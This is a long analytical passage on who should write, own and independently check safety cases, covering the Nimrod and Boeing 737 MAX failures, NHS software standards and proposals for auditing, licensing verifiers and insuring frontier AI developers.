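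The Nimrod team had this problem. If Recommendation 22.3 had been in force in 2001 and the MOD had written the safety case itself, the work would have fallen to the same overstretched team that did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully. Writing the reports would have taken much longer than reading them, and it is hard to see how the team would have found the time. Bringing the case in-house can help only if the operator also has, or hires, people who can write it.

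Operators also tend to join projects late. Kelly, whom the Military Aviation Authority cites, observed that safety cases are often written after the design is final, too late to influence it. By then an operator can change its procedures but may not be able to afford to move a pipe. The Authority therefore wants future operators involved while the purchasing official still owns the case.

Operators' lack of design knowledge is less serious for old systems if they follow advice from John McDermid and Kelly, both at the University of York, which Haddon-Cave endorsed. They thought it counterproductive to reconstruct the case that somebody should have written when the system was new. They advised authors to start from how the system is used, identify the hazards and ask which controls are inadequate now. Operators are well placed to do this, as were the Nimrod crews who knew about the blow-off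 valve.

But familiarity can also make people stop noticing danger. The Nimrod had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and Haddon-Cave said these "did not ring alarm bells" because people had come to regard them as normal. An author from the fleet might have known about every leak and still rated the danger as low, while an outsider seeing fuel drip near a hot pipe for the first time would have been more likely to ask about it.

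Operators gain from a favorable conclusion too. An operator earns nothing from a reactor while it is shut down, and an air force that grounds its aircraft cannot carry out its missions. When the Nimrod team took over hazard H73, it rated the risk too low even though it had no contractor's fee to earn. One fault that ONR associates with poor safety cases is an argument, "bolted on" after the decision has been made, that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable. An operator's own engineers can write that argument as easily as a consultant can, and they have to keep working with the manager who made the decision.

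The Military Aviation Authority wants independent reviewers who are free from undue "commercial, peer or rank / status pressures". Bringing a safety case in-house removes most of the commercial pressure on its author. It may increase the other two, because a junior officer who tells a squadron commander that an aircraft is unsafe puts their career at risk, whereas a consultant would risk losing a contract.

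Cullen's phrase "directly affected" can refer to two groups. The Piper Alpha explosions killed workers on the platform, while the company's directors, who were elsewhere, faced losses and blame. A safety case written by head-office engineers who seldom go offshore would count as in-house, but those engineers might know as little about daily work on the platform as a consultant does. Loader and Entec argued more specifically that the people who do the work should help write the case, as Recommendation 22.4 also proposes.

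The nuclear industry's experience suggests that legal ownership alone may not be enough. British nuclear operators have been responsible for their own safety cases for decades, but ONR's June 2026 guidance still lists lack of operator input, and authors who do not know the facility, among the possible reasons why a case fails to match the plant. ONR says the guidance is meant to help operators return their cases to practical use, rather than produce them mainly to satisfy the regulator. Haddon-Cave made the same complaints about the MOD. Supporters of in-house writing can reply that contractors drafted many of the nuclear cases, so the industry has tested operator ownership more than operator authorship.

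### Owning a case without typing it

Many people who accept Cullen's reasoning think the operator need only set the scope, supply the facts about daily use, challenge the drafts and decide what to do about the risks. They would let a consultant calculate failure rates and draft the text. This is close to ONR's position, and it fits Cullen's words, since an operator can use somebody else's calculations to demonstrate something to itself.

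Brown would probably have objected, because he said that the process had to happen in-house. It is harder to write without thinking than to read without thinking. A tired manager can read and accept a statement that the Nimrod's cross-feed duct carried hot air only while the engines were starting, but would need to ask someone before writing down when the duct was hot. An operator that hires a drafter therefore has to question the draft, and can easily skip this when time is short.

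The MOD owned the Nimrod safety case on paper, and an MOD official signed for it, but Haddon-Cave concluded that the Nimrod team had "outsourced its thinking". He later recalled that the safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. ONR warned in its earlier guidance that owning a safety case is not a "figure head" role.

To check whether an operator owns its safety case, an inspector could start by asking the named owner to explain it without the contractor present. The owner should be able to say which assumptions the argument depends on, what limits it places on operations and which controls are weakest. The Military Aviation Authority suggests similar questions for reviewers, including who is responsible for each weak control and how that person will be held to account. Someone who has only signed the case is unlikely to know what would make its conclusion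 false.

ONR advises its inspectors to talk to the operations and maintenance staff whose work the case describes, as well as to the people who wrote and reviewed it. At RAF Kinloss, an inspector who did this would soon have learned that the staff did not know the Nimrod had a safety case. Where staff do know about the case, the inspector can ask whether they saw a draft while there was still time to change it, and what they changed.

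The inspector can look in the drafts for signs that the operator read them. A contractor who has to learn a system from its paperwork will get some things wrong, so an owner who read the work properly should have sent some of it back. If several hundred pages drew no corrections, probably nobody at the operator compared them with the plant. The inspector can also check whether the case led to any changes, such as a new operating limit or maintenance schedule, and whether anyone revised it after an incident. When a duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, an owner who was using the safety case would have reread the parts about ducts.

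An operator can fake some of this by collecting signatures, holding a workshop for the attendance list, or asking the contractor to write both the comments on a draft and the replies. Major Holden, a transport safety consultant and former railway inspector, told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and did not check what was happening on the ground. They seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Auditors who checked for ownership in the same way would accept the MOD's signature on the Nimrod safety case as evidence of it.

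## The view that manufacturers should write the safety case

People who want manufacturers to write safety cases point to the designer's knowledge of the product. A manufacturer has the drawings, the test results, the failure rates of its suppliers' parts and the engineers who remember why they rejected an earlier design. An outsider can ask for documents but must first know which ones exist.

A manufacturer can also act on what it finds. It can start the safety case while the aircraft is still being designed, when moving a fuel pipe takes only some engineers' time. Operators tend to join too late for that.

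Supporters add that a manufacturer has a lot to lose from an accident. Courts can order it to pay damages and customers can cancel their orders, whereas a consultant who wrote a poor safety case might lose only a client.

Supporters of this view also argue that the company that profits from a system should have to prove it safe. If a regulator had to prove the system dangerous, the manufacturer would gain by skipping tests that might reveal problems, because the regulator would then have less evidence. When the manufacturer carries the burden of proof, a missing test counts against it. This arrangement works only if somebody outside the company can reject an unconvincing case. The argument also shows more clearly that the manufacturer must pay for the evidence than that it must write the safety case, since it could hire somebody else to do the writing.

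### How British rules divide the work

The MOD's contracts rely on the manufacturer's knowledge. Under the 2007 edition of the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, a contractor produced the safety case "on behalf of the Duty Holder", who was an MOD official. The contractor also had a say in accepting the risks of its own product, because it and the duty holder had to agree that each risk was low enough. If they could not agree, they negotiated with the help of an independent arbitrator acceptable to both.

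The Ministry of Defence (MOD) now reserves that decision for itself. *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the current edition, still requires the contractor to write the case, but allows only an accountable person named by the MOD to judge whether a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The MOD reasons that contractors know the engineering, while it knows how the forces operate equipment and which risks are acceptable. A joint safety committee is supposed to combine this knowledge. The contractor must also do work that could reveal counter-evidence, meaning signs that the system might not meet its safety requirements.

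Some contractors don't know enough about how the armed forces will use their product to estimate the risk to life. A pump manufacturer, for example, may know how often its pump seizes but not whether it will cool an engine or empty a sink. The MOD asks such contractors to summarise how the product can fail and what their analysis assumes, and others then work out who could be hurt.

In 2007 the MOD allowed the contractor to employ the independent safety auditor, subject to an MOD veto. Now the MOD appoints any independent auditor itself. Unless the contract provides for delivery of the full safety case, the accountable person may get only the contractor's safety case report. An independent auditor can ask for the underlying evidence, but the MOD does not have to appoint one.

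England's National Health Service (NHS) requires both the manufacturers of health software and the organizations that use it to assess the risk. It has had two standards for this since 2009, which NHS England describes in *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other care organizations that use their products. According to the NHS's AI and Digital Regulations Service, the manufacturer must share its clinical safety case report with the care organization, including any risk controls it is leaving to the organization. The organization then assesses how the software will work in its own setting.

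Suppose a company sells a prescribing program that cuts off the unit of a dose on narrow screens. The company knows about the fault, and the hospital knows that its night nurses use small tablets. Neither could write a complete safety case alone. If the company relies on wide screens to control the risk, it has to tell the hospital, and the hospital has to provide them. This division of work can still fail if the company's warning is vague or nobody at the hospital reads it.

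The NHS has had trouble enforcing the standards. In 11 focus groups it held in 2025, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers supported mandatory requirements but consistently said the existing ways of securing compliance were insufficient. For now, health bodies need only "have regard to" the two standards. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to bind health bodies and software suppliers, and the NHS consulted on revisions until September 2026.

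### An early argument about AI

Buhl and colleagues made a similar argument about AI developers in 2024, when there was no established method for writing AI safety cases. They thought it efficient to make developers responsible for identifying adequate safety practices, because developers tend to have more information, money and expertise than regulators. Some of what developers know is tacit, so they might struggle to pass it on even if the law required them to. Reviewers would presume a system unsafe until the developer showed otherwise, and separate teams within the company would write, review and stress-test the safety case.

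Buhl and colleagues mainly compare safety cases with fixed rules. They give good reasons to think that a developer can choose safety measures better than a regulator can prescribe them, but they do not compare a developer's safety case with one written by outsiders who have had full access to the company. They also warn that regulators who don't have to specify safety practices may rely more on industry and build up less expertise of their own, a problem American aviation regulators had already met at Boeing.

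### Delegation at Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every American airliner. The manufacturer shows that the design meets a long list of requirements, but the FAA does not require a single safety case for the whole aircraft. For complicated systems, the manufacturer writes a system safety assessment, which lists the ways the system can fail, rates their effects and argues that serious failures are rare enough.

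The FAA also lets some manufacturers carry out part of the approval, under a program called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). One Boeing engineer might write an analysis to show that a component meets a rule, and another Boeing employee, known as an authorized representative, might accept it on the FAA's behalf. The FAA decides which approvals to delegate and supervises the unit that handles them. It calls this unit "an independent group within the company", but Boeing pays its members. Under an older system, the FAA itself appointed individual engineers at manufacturers, whereas a company with an ODA selects its representatives.

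The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. On October 29, 2018, a MAX operated by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

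The fullest account of how Boeing assessed MCAS is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff spent 18 months on it and drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

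### The safety assessment of MCAS

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo, and promised airlines that their 737 pilots could switch to it without simulator training. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Boeing therefore had a financial reason to present any new system as a minor change.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to lift the nose in some steep maneuvers. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The original design could move it by up to 0.6 degrees and activated only when the aircraft had both a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and an unusually high g-force, which airline pilots would hardly ever encounter together.

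During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that the aircraft also handled poorly at low speed near a stall. It extended MCAS to cover this, removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. A false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor could now activate the software in ordinary flight. If the pilots corrected the stabilizer and the reading stayed high, MCAS could activate again a few seconds later, as it did more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

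Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". Under the usual targets in aviation, a major failure should happen less than once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one less than once in a billion. For a fleet that flies a million hours a year, these limits are equivalent to ten failures a year and one in a thousand years. The rating also affected the design, because no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) considered this contrary to an FAA requirement, though Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification complied with the rules.

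The "major" rating rested on Boeing's assumption that a crew would begin responding within about four seconds, by recognizing the stabilizer's movement, pulling the nose back up and, if necessary, cutting electrical power to the stabilizer. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, pointed out that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabilizer's movement but not the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off. The Lion Air pilots had to find the cause amid what the House committee called "a cacophony of confusing warnings".

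Boeing had evidence against the assumption. In 2012, before Boeing made MCAS more powerful, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Neither Boeing nor authorized representatives who knew about the result reported it to the FAA.

A flight the day before the Lion Air crash also shows how much Boeing expected of crews. The same aircraft had the same fault, and its pilots landed safely after a third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognized the problem and told them which switches to use. The fault was survivable, as Boeing had assumed, but this crew needed the extra pilot's help. Inexperience does not easily explain the crash the next day, since the captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s and the first officer more than 4,200.

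The pilots also could not have known that Boeing was relying on them to control an MCAS failure, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual. Under the NHS standards, a manufacturer that relies on its customer to control a hazard has to tell the customer.

### What Boeing told the FAA

At a meeting in 2013, Boeing staff said that if they emphasized the MCAS software as a new function, there might be "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders, including the FAA, as an addition to an existing system that adjusted the stabilizer. An authorized representative, a Boeing employee who was supposed to represent the FAA, agreed to this.

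In March 2016, as Boeing was making MCAS more powerful, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave the software out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. (Prosecutors later charged him with fraud over what he had told the agency, and a jury acquitted him.) Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the more powerful version, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training told the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2020) that they had not known about it. In a later audit, the OIG concluded that the FAA had not completely understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash.

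Knowledge was uneven within Boeing too. In 2015 an authorized representative asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, so at least one person had seen the danger. Yet the House committee found that Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. The argument from the manufacturer's knowledge assumes that this knowledge is shared across the company, but at a company of Boeing's size, the person who knows about a test result may never meet the person who signs the assessment.

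The FAA learned more after the Lion Air crash. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash followed three months later. Like the MOD team that took over hazard H73 on the Nimrod, the FAA made a serious misjudgment of its own once it had more of the facts. Better disclosure in 2016 would have let the FAA demand a different design, but it might not have done so.

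### Pressure on the delegated staff

Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives in 2016, the year it expanded MCAS. According to the House committee, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The figures are self-reported, and respondents may have differed from those who did not reply. Pressure can also come from workload and deadlines without anyone asking for a false approval. Even so, the results matter because the FAA relied on these people to tell Boeing when its work was not good enough.

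After the crashes, Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture and its delegated unit. In February 2024 the panel reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety, and doubts among staff about whether they could report problems without retaliation. By then Boeing had reorganized the unit so that ordinary managers had less power over its members. The panel thought this an improvement, but found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through pay and the rankings the company uses to decide whom to furlough first. An authorized representative who delays an aircraft may also need those managers' goodwill to get a transfer, or for the rest of their career.

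### The defense of delegation

The FAA says it cannot certify aircraft without delegating some of the work to manufacturers. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate committee in March 2019 that ending delegation would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. The office that supervised Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation, while Boeing's delegated unit had about 1,500. Recruiting 10,000 people would also be difficult, since many of the engineers who understand modern airliners already work for the companies that build them.

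Delegation also has a long record in the United States, where regulators have relied on private individuals for parts of aircraft certification since the 1920s. The Department of Transportation OIG credits the FAA with an "excellent safety record", and from 2010 to 2024 no crash of an American airline's passenger jet killed more than one person. It is hard to say how much delegation contributed, because pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also improved. The crash statistic also leaves out both MAX crashes because the airlines were foreign, although the FAA had certified the aircraft.

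Some defenders blame the rules instead. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and that FAA guidance did not adequately cover new technology in old models. The MAX was the 12th derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967, so reviewers concentrated on what had changed. A special committee that the transportation secretary appointed after the crashes asked experts whether certifying the MAX as a new type would have made it safer, and they consistently said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", saying the derivative route had let Boeing avoid modern crew-alerting systems and limited its study of how pilots would cope.

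The rules partly explain the "major" rating. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond quickly, and the NTSB complained that better methods of testing such assumptions were neither common nor required. An engineer with no stake in the MAX could have followed the same guidance and reached the same rating. But that engineer would have had less reason to ignore the ten-second test, and would not have had a promise about training to protect by describing MCAS as a small addition. Boeing's commercial interest therefore explains what the company disclosed better than it explains the original rating.

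### Writing and approving in the same company

The MAX supports the claim that manufacturers know most about their systems. Boeing had the ten-second test and an employee who asked about the single sensor, while airlines did not know that MCAS existed. An airline writing the safety assessment alone would have missed the software, and a consultant might have too. Boeing could also change the design, as supporters of manufacturers would expect. In 2016 it fixed a fuel switch that had shut down an engine on a test flight, though the House committee heard that some senior officials were reluctant. But it also used its control over the design to make MCAS stronger.

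The threat of liability did not protect passengers. The crashes and the grounding of the fleet cost Boeing around $20 billion, far more than simulator training would have, so a company that expected them would have paid for the training. Liability gives a manufacturer little reason to spend money preventing an accident it believes will not happen. Boeing could absorb smaller penalties more easily. By 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement cases open against the company, which it settled for $12 million, with up to $24 million more to follow. Boeing made more than $80 billion in gross profits over the period when most of the violations occurred.

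The burden of proof was the weakest part of the arrangement, because Boeing had to prove that the MAX was safe but its own employees could accept much of the proof. The FAA could still refuse approval, but its engineers could hardly do so for a version of MCAS they did not know about. The MAX example is therefore stronger evidence against letting a manufacturer approve its own safety assessment than against letting it write one. An outside approver would still have needed Boeing to disclose the ten-second test, or enough time and access to find it.

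Boeing's own safety assessment was also at fault in an earlier case involving the 787. After a battery fire on a parked 787 in Boston in 2013, the NTSB found that the assessment had not considered the most severe effects of such a fire, and that the FAA had reviewed the assessment without noticing the omission.

### Delegation in 2026

The FAA has kept delegating work to manufacturers, but it took some back from Boeing for a time. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate when it leaves the factory, but they don't approve the design. In May 2025 the agency renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of these aircraft in alternate weeks. The agency reported that production quality looked comparable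 whoever issued them, and let Boeing issue all of them again from July 20 (FAA, 2026).

This was an unusually direct comparison between a manufacturer's checkers and a regulator's, although Boeing's staff knew the FAA was watching. It tested whether the checkers could tell if a finished aircraft matched an approved design, which they can often do by looking at it. Rating MCAS required a judgment about how frightened pilots would behave, a skill the alternating weeks did not test.

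The FAA kept closer control of that kind of judgment when it approved a smaller version of the aircraft, the MAX-7, in August 2026. In its *FAA Statement on Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX-7* (2026), it says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, system safety assessments and human factors. The review took almost a decade, partly because Boeing had to redesign a system that keeps ice off the engines.

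## The view that outsiders should check or certify the safety case

Some people care less about who writes a safety case than about who decides whether to accept it. Since even an honest author can be biased, they want someone who gains nothing from approval to decide whether its argument is sound. Freedman and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield apply this to AI in an article for Fortune (2026). They note that an aircraft maker does not decide alone whether a plane is ready to fly, that drug companies do not approve their own trials, and that listed companies do not approve their own accounts.

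These examples are less reassuring than they seem, because an outsider with formal authority may still depend on the company in some other way. Boeing's own employees accepted much of the proof that the 737 MAX was safe, and listed companies pay the accountants who audit them.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicles, describes an extreme case in *Independence and Safety*. An assessor has to decide whether a robotaxi is safe enough for public roads. The assessor's boss, the head of engineering, will collect a large bonus if the approval comes on time, and threatens to fire the assessor and ruin their reputation if they refuse. Appealing to someone more senior may not help, because the chief executive may need the launch to secure the next round of funding. Koopman thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to work routinely against their own interests.

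### What an independent safety assessor does

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes several ways for an outside assessor to check a developer's claims, which would apply equally well to a school staircase. The assessor can repeat the slip test to see whether the result holds. They can question the method, since a test on a new grip strip may be a poor guide to how well a strip grips after two winters of use. They can also check the whole argument from evidence to claim for unstated assumptions, such as that the caretaker will always be at work. The Forum warns that documents describe how a safeguard is meant to work, so a careful assessor would also inspect the stairs on a wet morning.

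The assessor's opinion matters only if it affects the decision to release the product. Koopman asks whether a negative opinion blocks the release, gives managers a list of faults to fix first, or counts as advice they can ignore. He also asks whether anybody records the opinion. If a company cannot release its product without a positive assessment, managers who want to meet the deadline have a reason to fix what the assessor finds, but also a reason to look for a more lenient assessor.

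### Kinds of independence

An assessor can be independent of the design team, its managers, its budget, or the whole company. An assessor who did not work on the design has no work of their own to defend. One who reports to different managers can say no without angering the person who sets their pay. One who is independent of the budget does not lose income when the answer is unwelcome or the work takes longer than planned. One who is independent of the company has no job, shares or prospects there.

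An assessor can be independent in some ways and not in others. A Boeing employee who accepted a colleague's analysis on the FAA's behalf had not written it, but Boeing's managers could still affect that employee's pay. A consultant works outside the company but may need another contract from it.

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, has four levels of independence for assessors, I0 to I3. According to Koopman, the assessor at I0 and I1 is a different person from the one who did the work, at I2 someone outside the team, and at I3 someone outside the department. Even at I3, the assessor can work for the same company and hold stock options that a late launch would make worthless.

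UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, goes further. As Koopman summarizes it, assessors must disclose any potential conflict of interest and their basis for claiming technical competence. They must not have taken part in the engineering, and their management chain must be sufficiently independent of the design team's. For life-critical systems, an outside body must also accredit the assessor's independence. Koopman concludes that a consultancy may either help a company prepare for an assessment or carry it out, but not both.

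Disclosing an assessor's stock options informs readers but doesn't remove the temptation to favor the company. Separate management helps more, though in most companies the assessors and the developers both ultimately report to the chief executive. Koopman's own definition is stricter and requires reviewers to be competent and to have no substantive incentive to reach a particular conclusion. Few people would meet that standard, and even a regulator has an incentive to refuse approval if they would be blamed for a crash but not for delaying a useful product.

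### Auditing AI developers

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose similar rules for the companies that build the most capable AI. Private auditors would see a developer's confidential records, examine its models and interview its staff. They would verify the company's safety claims and judge its practices against outside standards. The audit would cover the whole organization, including AI systems it uses only internally.

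The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels. Brundage and colleagues consider the first level the best of current practice, but auditors at that level rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second level gives auditors more access, and the proposal recommends it as a near-term goal for leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. A second-level audit could miss something like Boeing's ten-second simulator test if a company wanted to hide it.

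Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors not own shares in the company they audit, and that other team members disclose theirs. People would also have to wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. The proposal allows some flexibility because many AI experts hold shares in AI companies, and excluding all of them might leave too few auditors. For example, a recent employee of the developer could work on a narrow technical question under a lead auditor with no such ties.

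The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations formed in December 2025, has published a standard called AEF-1. It bars payment that depends on the findings and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that its independence rules are full of loopholes because they overlook pending job offers and recent employment, treat family ties too leniently, and let donors avoid disclosing their stakes in AI companies. In a hypothetical example, Andy gives his sister his shares in the AI company they founded, then becomes an evaluator with money from the charity of their father, who was invited to invest in the company. While Andy is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

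The shortage of experts is a fair reason to tolerate some ties, but not to let an evaluator keep quiet about a job offer, since disclosing the offer would not reduce the number of experts.

### Who chooses and pays the checker

| Arrangement | Who can dismiss the checker | What the checker loses by a wrong approval |
|---|---|---|
| The author hires the checker | The author | Reputation, and perhaps damages in court |
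| The customer hires the checker | The customer | The customer's trust and future contracts |
| A regulator assigns the checker from a pool | The regulator | Its place in the pool |
| The state licenses competing verifiers and the author picks one | The author, by switching; the state, by revoking the license | Its license, and so all its clients |
| An insurer checks before it sells cover | The author, by changing insurer | The claims it has to pay, up to the policy limit |

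Most of these losses occur only if somebody discovers the mistake. If an unsafe system runs for ten years without an accident, the checker who approved it may be paid that whole time and lose nothing.

When the author hires the checker, the checker can lose a valuable client by refusing approval. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron for $25 million while earning another $27 million from it as a consultant. Even the risk of losing its whole business did not make Andersen careful enough, and it collapsed after Enron's accounts turned out to be fraudulent. The best defense of the arrangement is that the author can hire a checker immediately, without public funding.

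Charities fund much of the outside evaluation of AI, but a developer can still get rid of an evaluator it does not pay by refusing it access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues say this may put evaluators under implicit pressure to avoid findings that would damage their relationship with the developer.

A customer who hires the checker takes this power away from the author. If the customer's own staff will use the system, it also has a reason to want faults found. But the customer may need the system soon, and it has to notice if the checker hasn't done the work. The MOD failed to notice that QinetiQ had signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports.

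The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal clearinghouse accredit auditors, pay them from an industry fee and assign them to developers. An auditor could then refuse approval without losing the client, because the client did not choose it. Economists have tested a similar idea in experiments on paid auditors. But the fee would be opt-in, so a developer that disliked its auditors might be able to leave. According to the proposal, partisan influence on federal agencies is also growing, which could affect a body that assigns auditors. A plan published by Tech Policy Press would instead have an independent nonprofit run a pooled industry fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

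Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves special attention, but they do not choose a model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They wanted progress toward an alternative by the end of 2026. Lawmakers have so far mostly left the choice of auditor to developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that a law signed in July made Illinois the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Each developer will hire its own auditor, and annual audits will start in 2028.

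### Licensed verifiers

*Regulatory Markets*, which Hadfield wrote with a co-author at Anthropic, proposes that government decide what level of safety it wants and license private organizations to check for it. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these organizations. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, supporters argue that agencies understand AI less well than its developers do and that fixed rules go out of date. They also argue that private verifiers would be closer to the technology and would compete to develop better methods.

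In spring 2026, Connecticut passed a law setting up a pilot with up to five such verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. A California bill that offered developers protection from lawsuits failed.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, would apply the idea nationally. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months on whether the developer was adequately controlling catastrophic risks. It would also recommend corrections, and the developer would have to explain how it was responding. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could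 suspend the model's development or use. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports the bill.

The AI Frontiers essay, which the Institute for Law and AI republished, objects that developers would usually select and pay their verifiers. Developers would therefore have reason to choose lenient verifiers, and verifiers would have reason to become lenient.

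The threat of losing a license should counteract this, but it works less well when a verifier has few clients. Suppose a verifier has *k* clients who pay equal fees. If it refuses approval, it loses one client. If it approves wrongly and the government finds out, it loses its license and all *k* clients. Refusing therefore makes financial sense only if the chance of being found out is greater than 1/*k*, which is 10% with ten clients and about 33% with three. Few companies build the most capable AI, so *k* may be small. Brundage and colleagues encounter the same difficulty when they consider limiting how much of an auditor's revenue can come from one client. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15%, which may be too strict for such a small market.

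Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* answers that competition among verifiers will drive "a race to the top". Fathom is a nonprofit that wrote model legislation for the scheme. Verifiers would compete on rigor if developers' customers demanded a respected certificate, but they might compete on speed and leniency if developers only wanted to satisfy the law.

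A better reply is that the FRONTIER Act itself would make a wrong approval easier to discover before a disaster. The verifier would have to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. Officials could order another assessment at any time to check the verifier's findings. They would have to revoke a verifier's license if the models it had verified did not adequately control catastrophic risk, unless the verifier had reported the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored.

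The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A careless verifier could therefore lose its license but would owe the victims nothing. Supporters could reply that few firms would do the work if one missed fault could bankrupt them.

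### Insurers with their own money at risk

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that approved a dangerous model too easily would have to pay for the damage, and one that exaggerated the danger would lose customers to cheaper rivals. The insurer would not be independent by Koopman's definition, because it has a large stake in the outcome, but that stake gives it a reason to estimate the risk accurately.

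That incentive works only up to the policy limit. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million. Removing the risk completely would save the insurer only $1 million a year, so it would not pay inspectors more than that to try. Insurance therefore gives a checker good incentives to prevent moderate harms, but much weaker ones to prevent the catastrophes that worry people most.

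Insurers may also lack the information to check well. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that they cannot see how well companies control AI risks, and that cyber insurance became a mature market without developing a way to verify customers' security. The think tank recommends licensing independent verifiers and creating a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers. Insurers would then rely on the verifiers' reports, which again raises the question of who chooses the verifiers.

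Supporters of insurance have suggested ways to cover larger losses. Trout (2024) proposes that a government agency insure developers of the largest models and charge them a fee for each training run, linked to the computing power used and adjusted for efficiency. Such a fee would discourage larger models, but it would not reward a developer for making a model of the same size safer unless the fee also reflected safeguards. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes a mutual insurer, funded by the AI companies, that would enforce standards and review accidents. Members would help pay for each other's accidents, which would give them a reason to watch one another, but they would also share an interest in standards that were cheap to meet.

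Some of the people designing these checks have interests of their own. Trout and Dattani work for the AI Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. That company and Fathom also help fund AVERI, the nonprofit that led the auditing proposal, according to a January report in Fortune (2026). In an essay published by the Institute for Law and AI, a writer who discloses that he works for the same insurer asks whether insurers will reduce harm or merely help their customers avoid liability.

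### What outsiders do not know

The Frontier Model Forum accepts outside checks but says they cannot replace internal ones, because a developer's own teams know its systems best. That claim serves the developers the Forum represents, but it is also true. Brundage and colleagues report that outside AI assessors rarely have more than a few weeks and sometimes have only days. They rarely see training data or the inside of a model, and organizations that specialize in this work probably employ only a few hundred people full-time. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) adds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. More time would not solve every problem, since even well-resourced assessors struggle to design tests that measure what they are supposed to, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals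 for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

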